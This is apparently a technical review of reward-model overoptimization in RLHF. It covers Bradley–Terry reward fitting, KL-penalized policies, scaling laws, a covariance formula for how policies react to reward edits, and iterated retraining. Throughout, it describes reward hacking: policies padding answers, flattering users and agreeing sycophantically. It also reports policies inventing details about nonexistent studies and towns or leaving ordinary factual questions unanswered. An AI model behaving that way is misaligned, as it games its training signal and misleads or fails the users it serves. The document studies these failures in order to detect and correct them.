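# Training reward models and language-model policies together: bilevel and adversarial formulations

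## Reward models, policies and overoptimization

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that people prefer. People compare pairs of responses, a second model, called the reward model, learns from their choices to give any response a numerical score, and the language model then trains to earn high scores. The language model being trained is called the policy, which mathematically is a probability distribution over the responses to a prompt. The reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy trained against it for long enough tends to find exploits, which are kinds of response that the reward model scores well above their true quality.

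In the standard pipeline, developers fit the reward model once, freeze it, and train the policy against the frozen copy. Some researchers have proposed training the two together, so that the reward model changes as the policy does. It is unclear whether this gives the policy fewer errors to exploit or only moves it on to errors that nobody has corrected yet. The answer depends on how exploits arise in the standard pipeline.

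### From comparisons to scores

The pipeline described in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) begins with a language model already fine-tuned on good example responses. This model writes two responses to each of many prompts, and human labellers mark the one they prefer.

Getting from choices to scores takes an assumption about where the choices come from. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

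$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of winning the comparison. A lead of one point raises the higher-reward response's chance to 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to 95%.

The reward model $r_\phi$ is typically the starting model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts its parameters $\phi$ to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing the loss

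$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big],$$

where $y_w$ is the response that won the comparison, $y_l$ the one that lost, and $\mathcal{D}$ the collection of comparisons. The loss is close to zero when the winner outscores the loser by a wide margin, and it grows roughly in line with the margin when the reward model has the pair the wrong way round.

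This loss depends only on differences in score. Adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt does not change the predicted preferences, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that it does not change the best policy either. The loss is also averaged only over pairs of responses that the starting model wrote, so the scores of responses unlike those are extrapolations that no labeller has checked.

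### Training the policy

With the reward model frozen, the policy $\pi$ trains to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, normally the starting model. The second term penalizes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probability distribution is from the reference policy's. It is the average, over responses sampled from the policy, of the log of the ratio between a response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference policy. It is measured in nats and is zero when the two distributions are the same.

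This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r_\phi(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

with $Z(x)$ the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, substitute $\pi_r$ back in. For a single prompt the objective becomes $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r)$. The first part does not depend on the policy, and the second is never positive, so the best the policy can do is to equal $\pi_r$.

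The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much extra reward it takes to justify a given departure from the reference policy, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022). Their title comes from reading the formula as an update of beliefs, with the reference policy as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. The effect is easiest to see in the odds between two responses:

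$$\frac{\pi_r(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_r(y_2\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\;\exp\!\Big(\frac{r_\phi(x,y_1)-r_\phi(x,y_2)}{\beta}\Big).$$

A one-point lead in reward multiplies the reference odds by about 2.7 when $\beta = 1$ and by about 22,000 when $\beta = 0.1$. Errors in the reward model are exponentiated too. If it overrates one response by half a point, then at $\beta = 0.1$ the odds of that response against a correctly scored rival are about 150 times too high.

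As $\beta$ shrinks to zero, the policy collapses onto the single top-scoring response. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would happen even with a perfect reward model, so the penalty is needed partly to keep the policy's outputs varied. It also keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate.

Developers can't compute $Z(x)$ for a real language model because it sums over every possible response, so they approximate $\pi_r$ with reinforcement learning, most often proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and each update raises the probability of responses that score well after the penalty is subtracted. Direct Preference Optimization instead rearranges the formula to express the reward in terms of the policy, then fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model.

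### Overoptimization and its causes

Overoptimization is training a policy past the point where its responses start to get worse even though its reward-model score keeps rising. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) distinguishes this from the vaguer complaint that too much RLHF makes models wordy, sycophantic or rigid, even when no measurement shows reward hacking.

Detecting overoptimization requires a measure of quality that the policy is not trained on. Human judgement is too expensive to collect at every step, so most experiments instead use a larger model, whose score is called the gold reward. The proxy is a smaller reward model trained on preference labels from the larger model.

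The most developed explanation is distribution shift. The reward model learned from the starting model's outputs, but during policy training it scores outputs that become less and less like them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the example of length. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model learns that longer is better without limit, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers after length has stopped helping.

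More data of the same kind may not fix this. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, consider the case where developers have unlimited comparisons from the starting model. Training then finds the network parameters that do best on the starting model's outputs. Other parameters for the same network would generally do better on the current policy's outputs, and the difference between the two does not shrink as the dataset grows. This argument relies on the premise that no parameters reproduce human preferences exactly, which is a safe assumption for any reward model in use. If some did, they would fit best on all outputs, and the shift would do no harm in the limit of unlimited data.

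They illustrate the effect with a toy problem in which an action is a point in the plane, the true reward is a bumpy surface, and the reward model is a network with four hidden units. The reward model ranks pairs of points well in the region the initial policy samples. As the policy moves, the reward model becomes less accurate on the policy's samples, and the true reward rises and then falls. Reweighting the old comparisons toward those the current policy would be likely to produce, then refitting the reward model, restores enough accuracy for the policy to keep improving.

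The same correction helps on language models, but much of the gain may come from a separate change to the KL penalty, which weakens the result as evidence for the explanation. In a summarization task with a one-billion-parameter policy, Ackermann and colleagues raised the win rate against reference summaries, with the gold model as judge, from 59.6% with ordinary PPO to 71.7%. Their method also resets the KL penalty to measure distance from the latest policy instead of the original one. That change alone, with the old reward model, reached 67.5%, about two thirds of the gain. These comparisons come from single runs.

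Noise, as well as shift, can separate score from quality. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, selecting for high proxy scores partly selects for high noise, so the gold reward rises less than the proxy. Gao and colleagues show that under simple assumptions (for instance, that the gold reward and the noise are both normally distributed), the gold reward still rises whenever the proxy does. Such noise can therefore explain a disappointing gain but not a decline, which they attribute mainly to shift.

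If that is right, accuracy on a fixed test set should be a poor guide to how a reward model behaves in training, and recent results support this. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models as judges of short stories, then trained policies on the judges' verdicts. Judges that wrote out their reasoning were more accurate on held-out pairs of human stories than judges that answered directly. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, the direct judges trained the policy with the higher peak gold rating. Among successive versions of one reasoning judge, a version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%. The gold model was itself a direct judge, so it may have been biased towards policies trained by direct judges. When a different model compared 80 pairs of outputs, it preferred those policies in only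 42, so the ranking of the two kinds of judge is uncertain. The gap between test accuracy and usefulness in training is better supported, and earlier studies also reported it.

### How gold reward changes with distance

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure overoptimization systematically, on models of the GPT-3 generation. They used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimized against each proxy by reinforcement learning with PPO and, separately, by best-of-$n$ sampling, tracking the gold reward in both cases. Best-of-$n$ sampling leaves the policy unchanged, draws $n$ responses from it and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

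They plotted gold reward against $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the square root of the divergence from the initial policy, and found that two simple curves fit:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the methods and depend on the proxy ($b$ is unrelated to the penalty coefficient $\beta$). Roughly, $a$ measures how fast quality improves at first, and $b$ measures how strongly overoptimization reduces it. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and the reinforcement-learning curve at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. Larger proxies had smaller $b$, so a policy optimized against them could reach a larger $d$ before the gold reward began to fall. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it still held when they extended the data to $n = 60{,}000$.

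*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports the same rise and fall in Direct Preference Optimization and two related methods, none of which has a separate reward model to exploit. The reinforcement-learning curve fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted them about equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the rise and fall.

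A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves but does not correct the reward model's errors. In the setup of Gao and colleagues, adding the penalty raised the proxy score that the policy reached at a given distance but gave no measurable improvement in the gold reward. The policy stopped sooner on the same curve of gold reward against distance, much as it would have if the run had ended early. They warn that this result may depend on their hyperparameters, and they ran their other reinforcement-learning experiments without a penalty. A strong penalty can also stop a policy too soon. When Raychev and colleagues lowered the penalty weight $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.002, the peak gold rating rose from 357 to 1,122.

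How far the policy ought to go depends on how much the reward model has learned, and the 2022 experiments found no clean law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, the achievable gain in gold reward grows like

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}.$$

The derivation treats the gold rewards of responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A policy that stays within $K$ nats of a reference policy chosen independently of the rewards can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the best of these lies at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2M)}$ above the mean. The lower of these two limits caps the gain, so the budget $K$ should grow with $\log M$. Ten times as many comparisons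 should raise it by only about 2.3 nats.

To test the dependence on $M$, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variance in peak gold reward, compared with 99.0% for $\log M$, 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. Returns therefore diminish very sharply for that proxy, but the exact form remains uncertain. The advantage of $\sqrt{\log M}$ over $\log M$ is clearer for the larger proxies. These results come from best-of-$n$ selection and from reweighting sampled responses by the exponential formula above. No policies were trained, so the law describes the ideal solution and not what PPO does on the way to it.

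The upper bound holds however the reward model is fitted to the comparisons. Within its assumptions, no method of training the reward model and the policy together can exceed it without new information. The bound also assumes that the pairs were chosen before anything was known about the rewards, so it doesn't cover the common practice of collecting new comparisons on the policy's latest outputs. There is still room to improve below the bound, because with an ordinary reward model the policy's true reward can start to fall long before the information in the comparisons is exhausted.

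One proposal is to choose the reward model by accounting for how training on its scores will change the policy. The other is to keep training the reward model against the policy's current outputs, so that a response it overrates soon loses its high score.

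## How a policy responds when its reward model changes

Both proposals depend on how a policy responds to a change in its rewards. For the optimal policy, a short calculation from the closed-form solution gives this response and shows how correcting one exploit can make another grow.

### The covariance formula

Suppose developers edit the reward model by adding an amount $\Delta(x,y)$ to each response's score. Let $\pi$ be the optimal policy for the old reward $r$, and $\pi'$ the optimal policy for $r+\Delta$, with the same $\beta$ and the same reference policy. Dividing one closed-form solution by the other gives

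$$\pi'(y\mid x) = \pi(y\mid x)\;\frac{e^{\Delta(x,y)/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi}\big[e^{\Delta(x,y')/\beta}\big]}.$$

The reference policy no longer appears because $\pi$ already contains it, so we can compute the policy's response from only the old policy and the change in reward.

Now take any feature $f(x,y)$, meaning a number computed from a response, such as its word count, or 1 if it flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't. For a single prompt, averaging $f$ under the new policy and subtracting its old average gives

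$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[f]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi}\big(f,\,e^{\Delta/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[e^{\Delta/\beta}\big]}.$$

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove this identity for the step from the reference policy to the trained policy. The same algebra covers the step from one trained policy to the next. When the edit is small compared with $\beta$, $e^{\Delta/\beta}$ is close to $1+\Delta/\beta$, and the expression simplifies to

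$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[f]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f] \approx \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi}(f,\Delta).$$

If responses with more of the feature than average also gain more score than average, the covariance is positive and the feature becomes more common. For a whole dataset, one computes the covariance within each prompt and then averages over prompts, because the policy's probabilities sum to one for each prompt separately.

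An edit to the reward model can change features of the policy's responses that it does not target. If the policy's longer responses tend to contain more lists, then raising the score of lists also makes responses longer. Similarly, a small edit raises the policy's average gold reward if, among its current responses to the same prompt, those with higher gold reward tend to gain more score from the edit.

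Shapira and colleagues tested whether the sign of the covariance predicts changes in sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's belief even when it is wrong. A language model wrote 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake for each prompt in a set containing mistaken beliefs, and public reward models scored them. The agreeing responses scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Best-of-$n$ sampling from a different model then made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the formula predicts. Some of the difference in score may be due to the encouraging tone of the agreeing responses rather than the agreement itself.

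### Three answers to one prompt

If an edit doesn't change a response's score, then $\Delta = 0$ for that response, and its probability changes only through the denominator of the first formula. That denominator is the same for every response to the prompt, so the odds between any two unedited responses don't change. When a correction takes probability away from one exploit, all the other responses gain it in proportion to the probability they already had, so the remaining exploits become more likely along with the good answers.

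Suppose a prompt has three possible answers: a plain good one, a padded one and one that flatters the user. Only the plain answer has any true value, but the reward model scores the other two much higher. With $\beta = 0.5$, the optimal policies are as follows.

| | Reference policy | True value | Original score | Policy under original scores | Padded answer corrected to 0 | Both corrected to 0 |
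|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 90.99% | 1 | 1 | 2.4% | 74.6% | 98.7% |
| Padded answer | 9% | 0 | 4 | 96.8% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| Flattering answer | 0.01% | 0 | 5 | 0.8% | 24.4% | about 0% |
| Gold reward | 0.91 | | | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| KL from reference (nats) | 0 | | | 2.25 | 1.74 | 0.05 |

Each answer's share of outputs is proportional to its reference probability times $e^{r/\beta}$. Under the original scores, this product is $0.9099\,e^{2} \approx 6.7$ for the plain answer, $0.09\,e^{8} \approx 268.3$ for the padded one and $0.0001\,e^{10} \approx 2.2$ for the flattering one. The flattering answer has the highest score but makes up only 0.8% of outputs because its reference probability is so low.

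Suppose developers notice the padding and correct that answer's score to 0. Its product falls from 268.3 to 0.09, and the shares of the other two answers both grow about 31-fold. The plain answer rises from 2.4% to 74.6% and the flattering answer from 0.8% to 24.4%, so the odds between them remain about three to one. If the developers then correct the flattering answer as well, the plain answer reaches 98.7%. The policy becomes better than the reference policy, which had a gold reward of 0.91 before any training, only after both corrections.

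The factor of 31 is large because padding made up almost all of the outputs. Removing an exploit that makes up a share $p$ of the outputs multiplies the probability of every other output by about $1/(1-p)$. If padding had made up only 10% of outputs, removing it would have raised the probability of the other answers by about a ninth. Correcting an exploit early should therefore make other exploits grow less than correcting it late.

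The developers could easily have missed the flattering answer the first time. A sample of 100 outputs from the original policy has about a 45% chance of containing no flattering answer. They would need about 376 outputs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

### Telling reduction from relocation

A correction achieves *reduction* if it raises the policy's gold reward, and it causes *relocation* if it makes an uncorrected exploit more common. The first correction in the example does both, but relocation can also happen without reduction. If the flattering answer were harmful, with a true value of −4, the same correction would lower the gold reward from about −0.01 to −0.23.

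Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) classify corrections similarly in *Reward Bias Substitution*. When a correction shifts another spurious feature, they call the result a contaminated success if true reward rises and bias substitution if it does not. They call it overcorrection when true reward falls but no other spurious feature shifts. Their definition of a shift includes decreases, so it is broader than relocation.

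They prove that no test on a fixed set of prompts and responses can distinguish these outcomes, even if the test includes the true reward. The proof constructs four reference policies with identical scores on the fixed test set. The same reward model and the same correction lead to a different outcome for each policy: clean success, contaminated success, bias substitution or overcorrection. The three-answer example shows why this is possible. If the flattering answer's reference probability were one in a million instead of one in ten thousand, the first correction would leave it at 0.3% of outputs instead of 24.4%, although the reward model would have the same errors.

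Telling the outcomes apart requires outputs from the policies trained before and after the correction. Developers should compare the gold reward of these policies at matched KL, because a correction usually changes the size of the score differences and so changes how far the policy moves. In the example, dividing all three original scores by ten would correct no errors, but it would raise the gold reward from 0.02 to 0.85 by keeping the policy close to the reference policy. The first correction still improves the gold reward when KL is matched. The corrected policy lies 1.74 nats from the reference policy and has a gold reward of 0.75. With the original scores, a $\beta$ of about 0.71 puts the policy at the same distance, but its gold reward is only 0.13.

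Comparing policies at equal KL works best when they come from the same training algorithm. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-$n$ sampling, both to improve the gold reward and to overoptimize. They also point out that a policy can drift in directions unrelated to the reward, which adds KL without changing the proxy or gold reward. Training the reward model and the policy together may change the algorithm as well as the scores, so comparing whole curves of gold reward against KL, including their peaks, is safer than comparing single points.

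Developers also need to count each exploit separately, since a rise in gold reward can hide the growth of an exploit. They need to compare these counts with those from a run that continues on the uncorrected reward model, because exploits often grow during ordinary training too. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives separate counts for several biases in the judges that scored a policy. In almost every run, the incidence of the exploit rose by at least 40% in the 100 steps after the exploit took hold. The exception was a formatting bias on one dataset, and the paper suggests that the small policy model had trouble writing text with such a strict structure. This would fit the example, where an exploit's growth depends on its reference probability as well as its score.

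Published work rarely includes both measurements. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 papers on correcting biases in preference learning and found none that reported enough to establish a clean success. Even a thorough count covers only the exploits someone has listed, and a corrected reward model may have others. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a policy exploited a retrained reward model in mostly new ways. The difference between the proxy reward and the gold reward is a useful complement because it can reveal an exploit that nobody has named.

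### Forecasting the response before training

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, call this difference rent, after the economists' term for income gained without creating anything of value. They standardize both rewards and measure rent in standard deviations. In their experiments, policies trained against two equally accurate reward models developed different exploits. Policies trained against a reward model built on Qwen invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in response to 97–100% of test questions. Those trained against one built on Llama did so for only 17–30%, but they left 67–98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead.

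Sycophancy did not grow under either reward model, even though both scored sycophantic answers much higher than their quality warranted. Each gave about the same score to answers that followed a user's wrong suggestion and answers that did not. The covariance between sycophancy and the score was therefore small, so training did little to make the policy more sycophantic. A policy learns to exploit a reward model's error more over training only if the error raises a response's score relative to the alternatives.

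*Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, tested whether the covariance formula can predict how a policy will react to an edited reward model before any training on it. The researchers changed how a reward model scored four features: headers and bold text, list markers, a closing summary, and a list of resources. For each feature, they built pairs of responses that were identical except that one had the feature deleted, then retrained the reward model to score the feature higher or lower.

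Each edited reward model had a higher or lower setting for each of the four features. The researchers used eight of the 16 possible combinations, chosen by a fractional factorial design so that they could still separate the main effect of each feature. They also trained a placebo on the same pairs, with labels that kept the original score differences.

The experiment used six policies already trained for 600 steps against the original reward model. After a short warm-up on the placebo, each policy trained for 200 steps against each of the nine reward models, for a total of 54 runs. Before these runs, Wang and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each of 200 prompts from every policy, scored them with all nine reward models and finalized their forecasts.

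They compared the covariance forecast with one based on deletion effects. A feature's deletion effect is the average drop in score from deleting the feature from a response and keeping everything else. The second forecast multiplies the change in each deletion effect by the covariances among the features. The two forecasts agree if the reward model adds a fixed amount for each listed feature and the deletion changes nothing else. Real reward models do not always meet these conditions. Deleting headers and bold text lowered the original score by 0.17 standard deviations and deleting list markers lowered it by 0.03, but deleting both lowered it by 0.49, more than the sum of the two.

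Two of the edited reward models drove many responses to the length limit, so Wang and colleagues excluded them from the main analysis under a rule set in advance. For the other six, 20 changes in the four features had the same predicted direction for every starting policy, and by the end of training all 20 matched the direction given by both forecasts. The covariance forecast predicted the size of changes better, explaining 82% of the changes in headers, list markers and length, compared with 50% for the price forecast.

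Nearly all of that advantage came from length, where the covariance forecast explained 84% of the change and the feature-reward forecast explained 7%. For headers, the feature-reward forecast did better, explaining 87% against 71%. Length has no separate reward in that forecast because nobody can delete it while keeping the rest of a response. A reward model edited to favour headers probably also gave higher scores to the long responses that contained them. The covariance with the full change in score includes this side effect, but the rewards for individual features do not.

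These percentages were calculated with one fitted coefficient per feature, so they test the pattern of changes more than their absolute size. The fitted coefficients were between 41 and 49, far below the formula's $1/\beta = 200$. Early in training, the change is roughly the covariance times the learning rate times the number of steps, which does not depend on $\beta$. In separate runs of 400 steps, the change levelled off at about half of what $1/\beta$ implies.

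Wang and colleagues tested the same coefficients on a more realistic edit, replacing the original reward model with each of three others trained on more data. Without refitting, the covariance forecast explained 66% of the changes. Rent fell and gold reward rose under all three, while formatting and length increased. The increase does not by itself show relocation, because formatting also earned some gold reward.

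To forecast rent, one substitutes rent for the feature $f$. Wang and colleagues measured rent with the original reward model throughout, so the edits did not alter the measure. Over steps 20–30, the forecast ranked the six edits by their effect on rent with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.94, which means one neighbouring pair was in the wrong order. The correlation for gold reward was 0.89. However, these early effects on rent were tiny, at most 0.03 standard deviations.

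By steps 160–200, the ranking had reversed, with a correlation of −0.77. One edit lowered the scores of headers and summaries and raised those of lists. The forecast ranked it best of the six at lowering rent, and it did lower rent the most in the first 30 steps. By the end, it had raised rent by 0.23 standard deviations, more than any other edit, mainly because gold reward had fallen. The reversal also occurred under a different training algorithm and when every reward model started with the same spread of scores, but not with the three replacement reward models.

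### Where first-order forecasts fail

The simple formula is a first-order approximation, so it should become less accurate as edits get larger. One can think of a large edit as many small ones made in sequence. Each moves the policy according to the covariance under the policy reached so far, and adding them up gives an exact result:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[f]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f] = \frac{1}{\beta}\int_0^1 \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_s}(f,\Delta)\,ds,$$

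where $\pi_s$ is the optimal policy for the partly edited reward $r+s\Delta$. A first-order forecast uses the covariance at the start for the whole path. In the three-answer example, it predicts that correcting the padded answer will lower that answer's share by 25 percentage points and raise the flattering answer's by 6. The true figures are 96 and 24. For a cut of only 0.1 points in the padded answer's score, the predicted rise in the flattering answer is 0.15 percentage points, close to the true 0.17.

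Correcting a widespread exploit is a large edit of this kind, because it lowers the score of something the policy does often. In the factorial runs, policies moved furthest from their starting points when the score for headers fell, and they removed two to three times as much header formatting as the forecast implied. The late rise in rent was also greatest in the runs that had moved furthest. In a later experiment with increases and cuts of equal size, policies again moved further after the cuts, but larger moves did not consistently bring larger drops in gold reward, so it is unclear whether distance caused the earlier loss of quality.

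The covariance also changed during training. Wang and colleagues recomputed it on the policies' new outputs after 400 training steps with reduced formatting scores. At $\beta = 0.02$ it had doubled, and at $\beta = 0.005$ it had changed sign, so that the edited reward model favoured formatting relative to the placebo. They recommend repeating the calculation at a checkpoint during training.

Proportional sharing is also a property of the optimal policy, and real training may depart from it. Responses share the same network weights, so lowering the probability of one affects the others unevenly. In a simplified model of training, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) shows that when a training step lowers one output's probability, most of the lost probability goes to the most likely remaining output. *SPS* (2026) describes the same effect in reinforcement learning when a few tokens (words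 or parts of words) dominate the distribution. The effect would help if the most likely alternative to a corrected exploit is a good answer, but if it is another exploit, relocation could be worse than the closed-form solution predicts.

Rare responses with high scores also make the policy's behavior harder to forecast, especially when $\beta$ is small. Under the original scores in the example, padding dominates at $\beta = 0.5$, but at $\beta = 0.1$ the flattering answer would make up 96% of outputs. Shapira and colleagues give a general version of this case, in which the average scores of two kinds of response predict that one kind will become more common, but strong optimization makes the other more common. A forecast based on samples can miss such responses. Sixteen outputs from the original policy would include no flattering answer 88% of the time, but after the padding has been corrected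 and the policy retrained, sixteen new outputs would include at least one 99% of the time.

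## Retraining the reward model on the current policy's outputs

The most direct way to keep a reward model accurate as the policy changes is to collect new comparisons and retrain it. In alternating retraining, the current policy generates pairs of responses, labellers choose between them, and developers fit a new reward model to the choices. They then freeze that reward model, train a policy against it, and start the next round from the new policy's outputs. Because each model is trained while the other is fixed, neither step accounts for how the other model will change in response.

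Language-model developers already use this procedure widely, usually under the name iterated RLHF, so it is the baseline for both bilevel and adversarial methods. To justify its extra complexity, either kind of method has to outperform alternating retraining with the same number of labels.

### Stable and optimal reward models

The theory of repeated retraining comes from work on predictions that influence the outcomes they predict. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) covers such cases in general, and *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) applies the theory to reward models. A reward model's scores influence the policy, which determines the responses the reward model has to score next.

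Let $\mathcal{D}(\phi)$ be the distribution of labelled comparisons between responses from the policy that is optimal for $r_\phi$, and let $\ell(z;\phi)$ be the Bradley–Terry loss on one comparison $z$. Each round of retraining takes the step

$$\phi_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\phi_t)}\big[\ell(z;\phi)\big].$$

A reward model is performatively stable if this step leaves it unchanged:

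$$\phi_{\mathrm{PS}} = \arg\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\phi_{\mathrm{PS}})}\big[\ell(z;\phi)\big].$$

It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when each candidate faces the comparisons that it itself brings about:

$$\phi_{\mathrm{PO}} = \arg\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\phi)}\big[\ell(z;\phi)\big].$$

The definition of stability keeps the comparisons fixed while $\phi$ varies, whereas in the definition of optimality they change with $\phi$. A stable reward model therefore only has to be the best one for its own policy's outputs.

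If repeated retraining converges, it converges to a stable reward model, but not generally to an optimal one, because each round leaves out the response term, the part of the gradient that comes from the change in the policy. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) that stable models can be far from optimal. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) that stability is much easier to check than optimality. Developers can check stability by retraining a reward model once on its own policy's outputs and seeing whether it changes. To confirm that it is optimal, they would have to compare it with every other possible reward model, each on the outputs of its own policy.

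Both definitions concern the reward model's loss, not the policy's gold reward. Stability alone does not rule out overoptimization, although Wolf and colleagues suggest that a policy would not overoptimize a stable reward model. Suppose that the policy always gives the flattering answer from the three-answer example. Every new comparison then compares that answer with itself, so all reward models have the same loss, $\log 2$. The existing reward model therefore minimizes the loss and is stable, yet the policy's gold reward is zero. A KL penalty prevents complete collapse, but comparisons between nearly identical responses still provide very little information for training a reward model.

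### When repeated retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the data do not react too strongly to the model. Smoothness means that the gradient of the loss changes by at most $L$ times any change in the parameters or the data. Strong convexity means that the loss curves upward in every direction of parameter space, with curvature at least $\gamma$. The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits the reaction of the data: moving the parameters by one unit shifts the distribution of comparisons by at most $\varepsilon$ in earth mover's distance, the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. If $\varepsilon L/\gamma < 1$, there is exactly one stable model, and

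$$\|\phi_t-\phi_{\mathrm{PS}}\| \;\le\; \Big(\frac{\varepsilon L}{\gamma}\Big)^{t}\,\|\phi_0-\phi_{\mathrm{PS}}\|.$$

Each round's change is smaller than the last because strong convexity limits how far the best parameters move when the data shift, and low sensitivity limits how far the data shift when the parameters move. Four rounds remove at least about 94% of the initial distance with a ratio of 0.5, but only at least about 34% with a ratio of 0.9. If the loss also changes at a rate of at most $K$ as the data change, every stable model lies within $2K\varepsilon/\gamma$ of every optimal one.

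Retraining can fail if any one of these conditions does not hold. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, a model predicts a number between 0 and 1. The outcome is 1 if the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise. Retraining makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0 forever, and no stable prediction exists.

A similar cycle could occur in the three-answer example. After developers correct the padded answer's score, the new policy gives that answer only 1% of the time. If they fit the next reward model only to the newest comparisons, it may score flattery low, but the data may contain too few padded answers to preserve the earlier correction. If the score for padding returned to 4 while the score for flattery fell to 0, the policy would again give the padded answer in 97.6% of outputs. Keeping the old comparisons in the training set would preserve both corrections.

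Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023) emphasize in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* that neural networks do not meet the condition of strong convexity in the parameters. The Bradley–Terry loss fails this condition even for very simple reward models with a constant term, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the loss unchanged. Mofakhami and colleagues instead assume that the loss is strongly convex in the prediction, with a slope of at most $M$, and that similar predictions lead to similar data. Retraining then converges to a stable model, or to a small neighbourhood of one if the set of functions the network can represent is not convex.

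Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, sharpen the requirement to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,M/\gamma < 1$, where $\varepsilon$ now relates the mean squared change in predictions to the chi-squared divergence between the resulting distributions. They also show that this rate of convergence is the best possible for retraining on the latest data under their assumptions.

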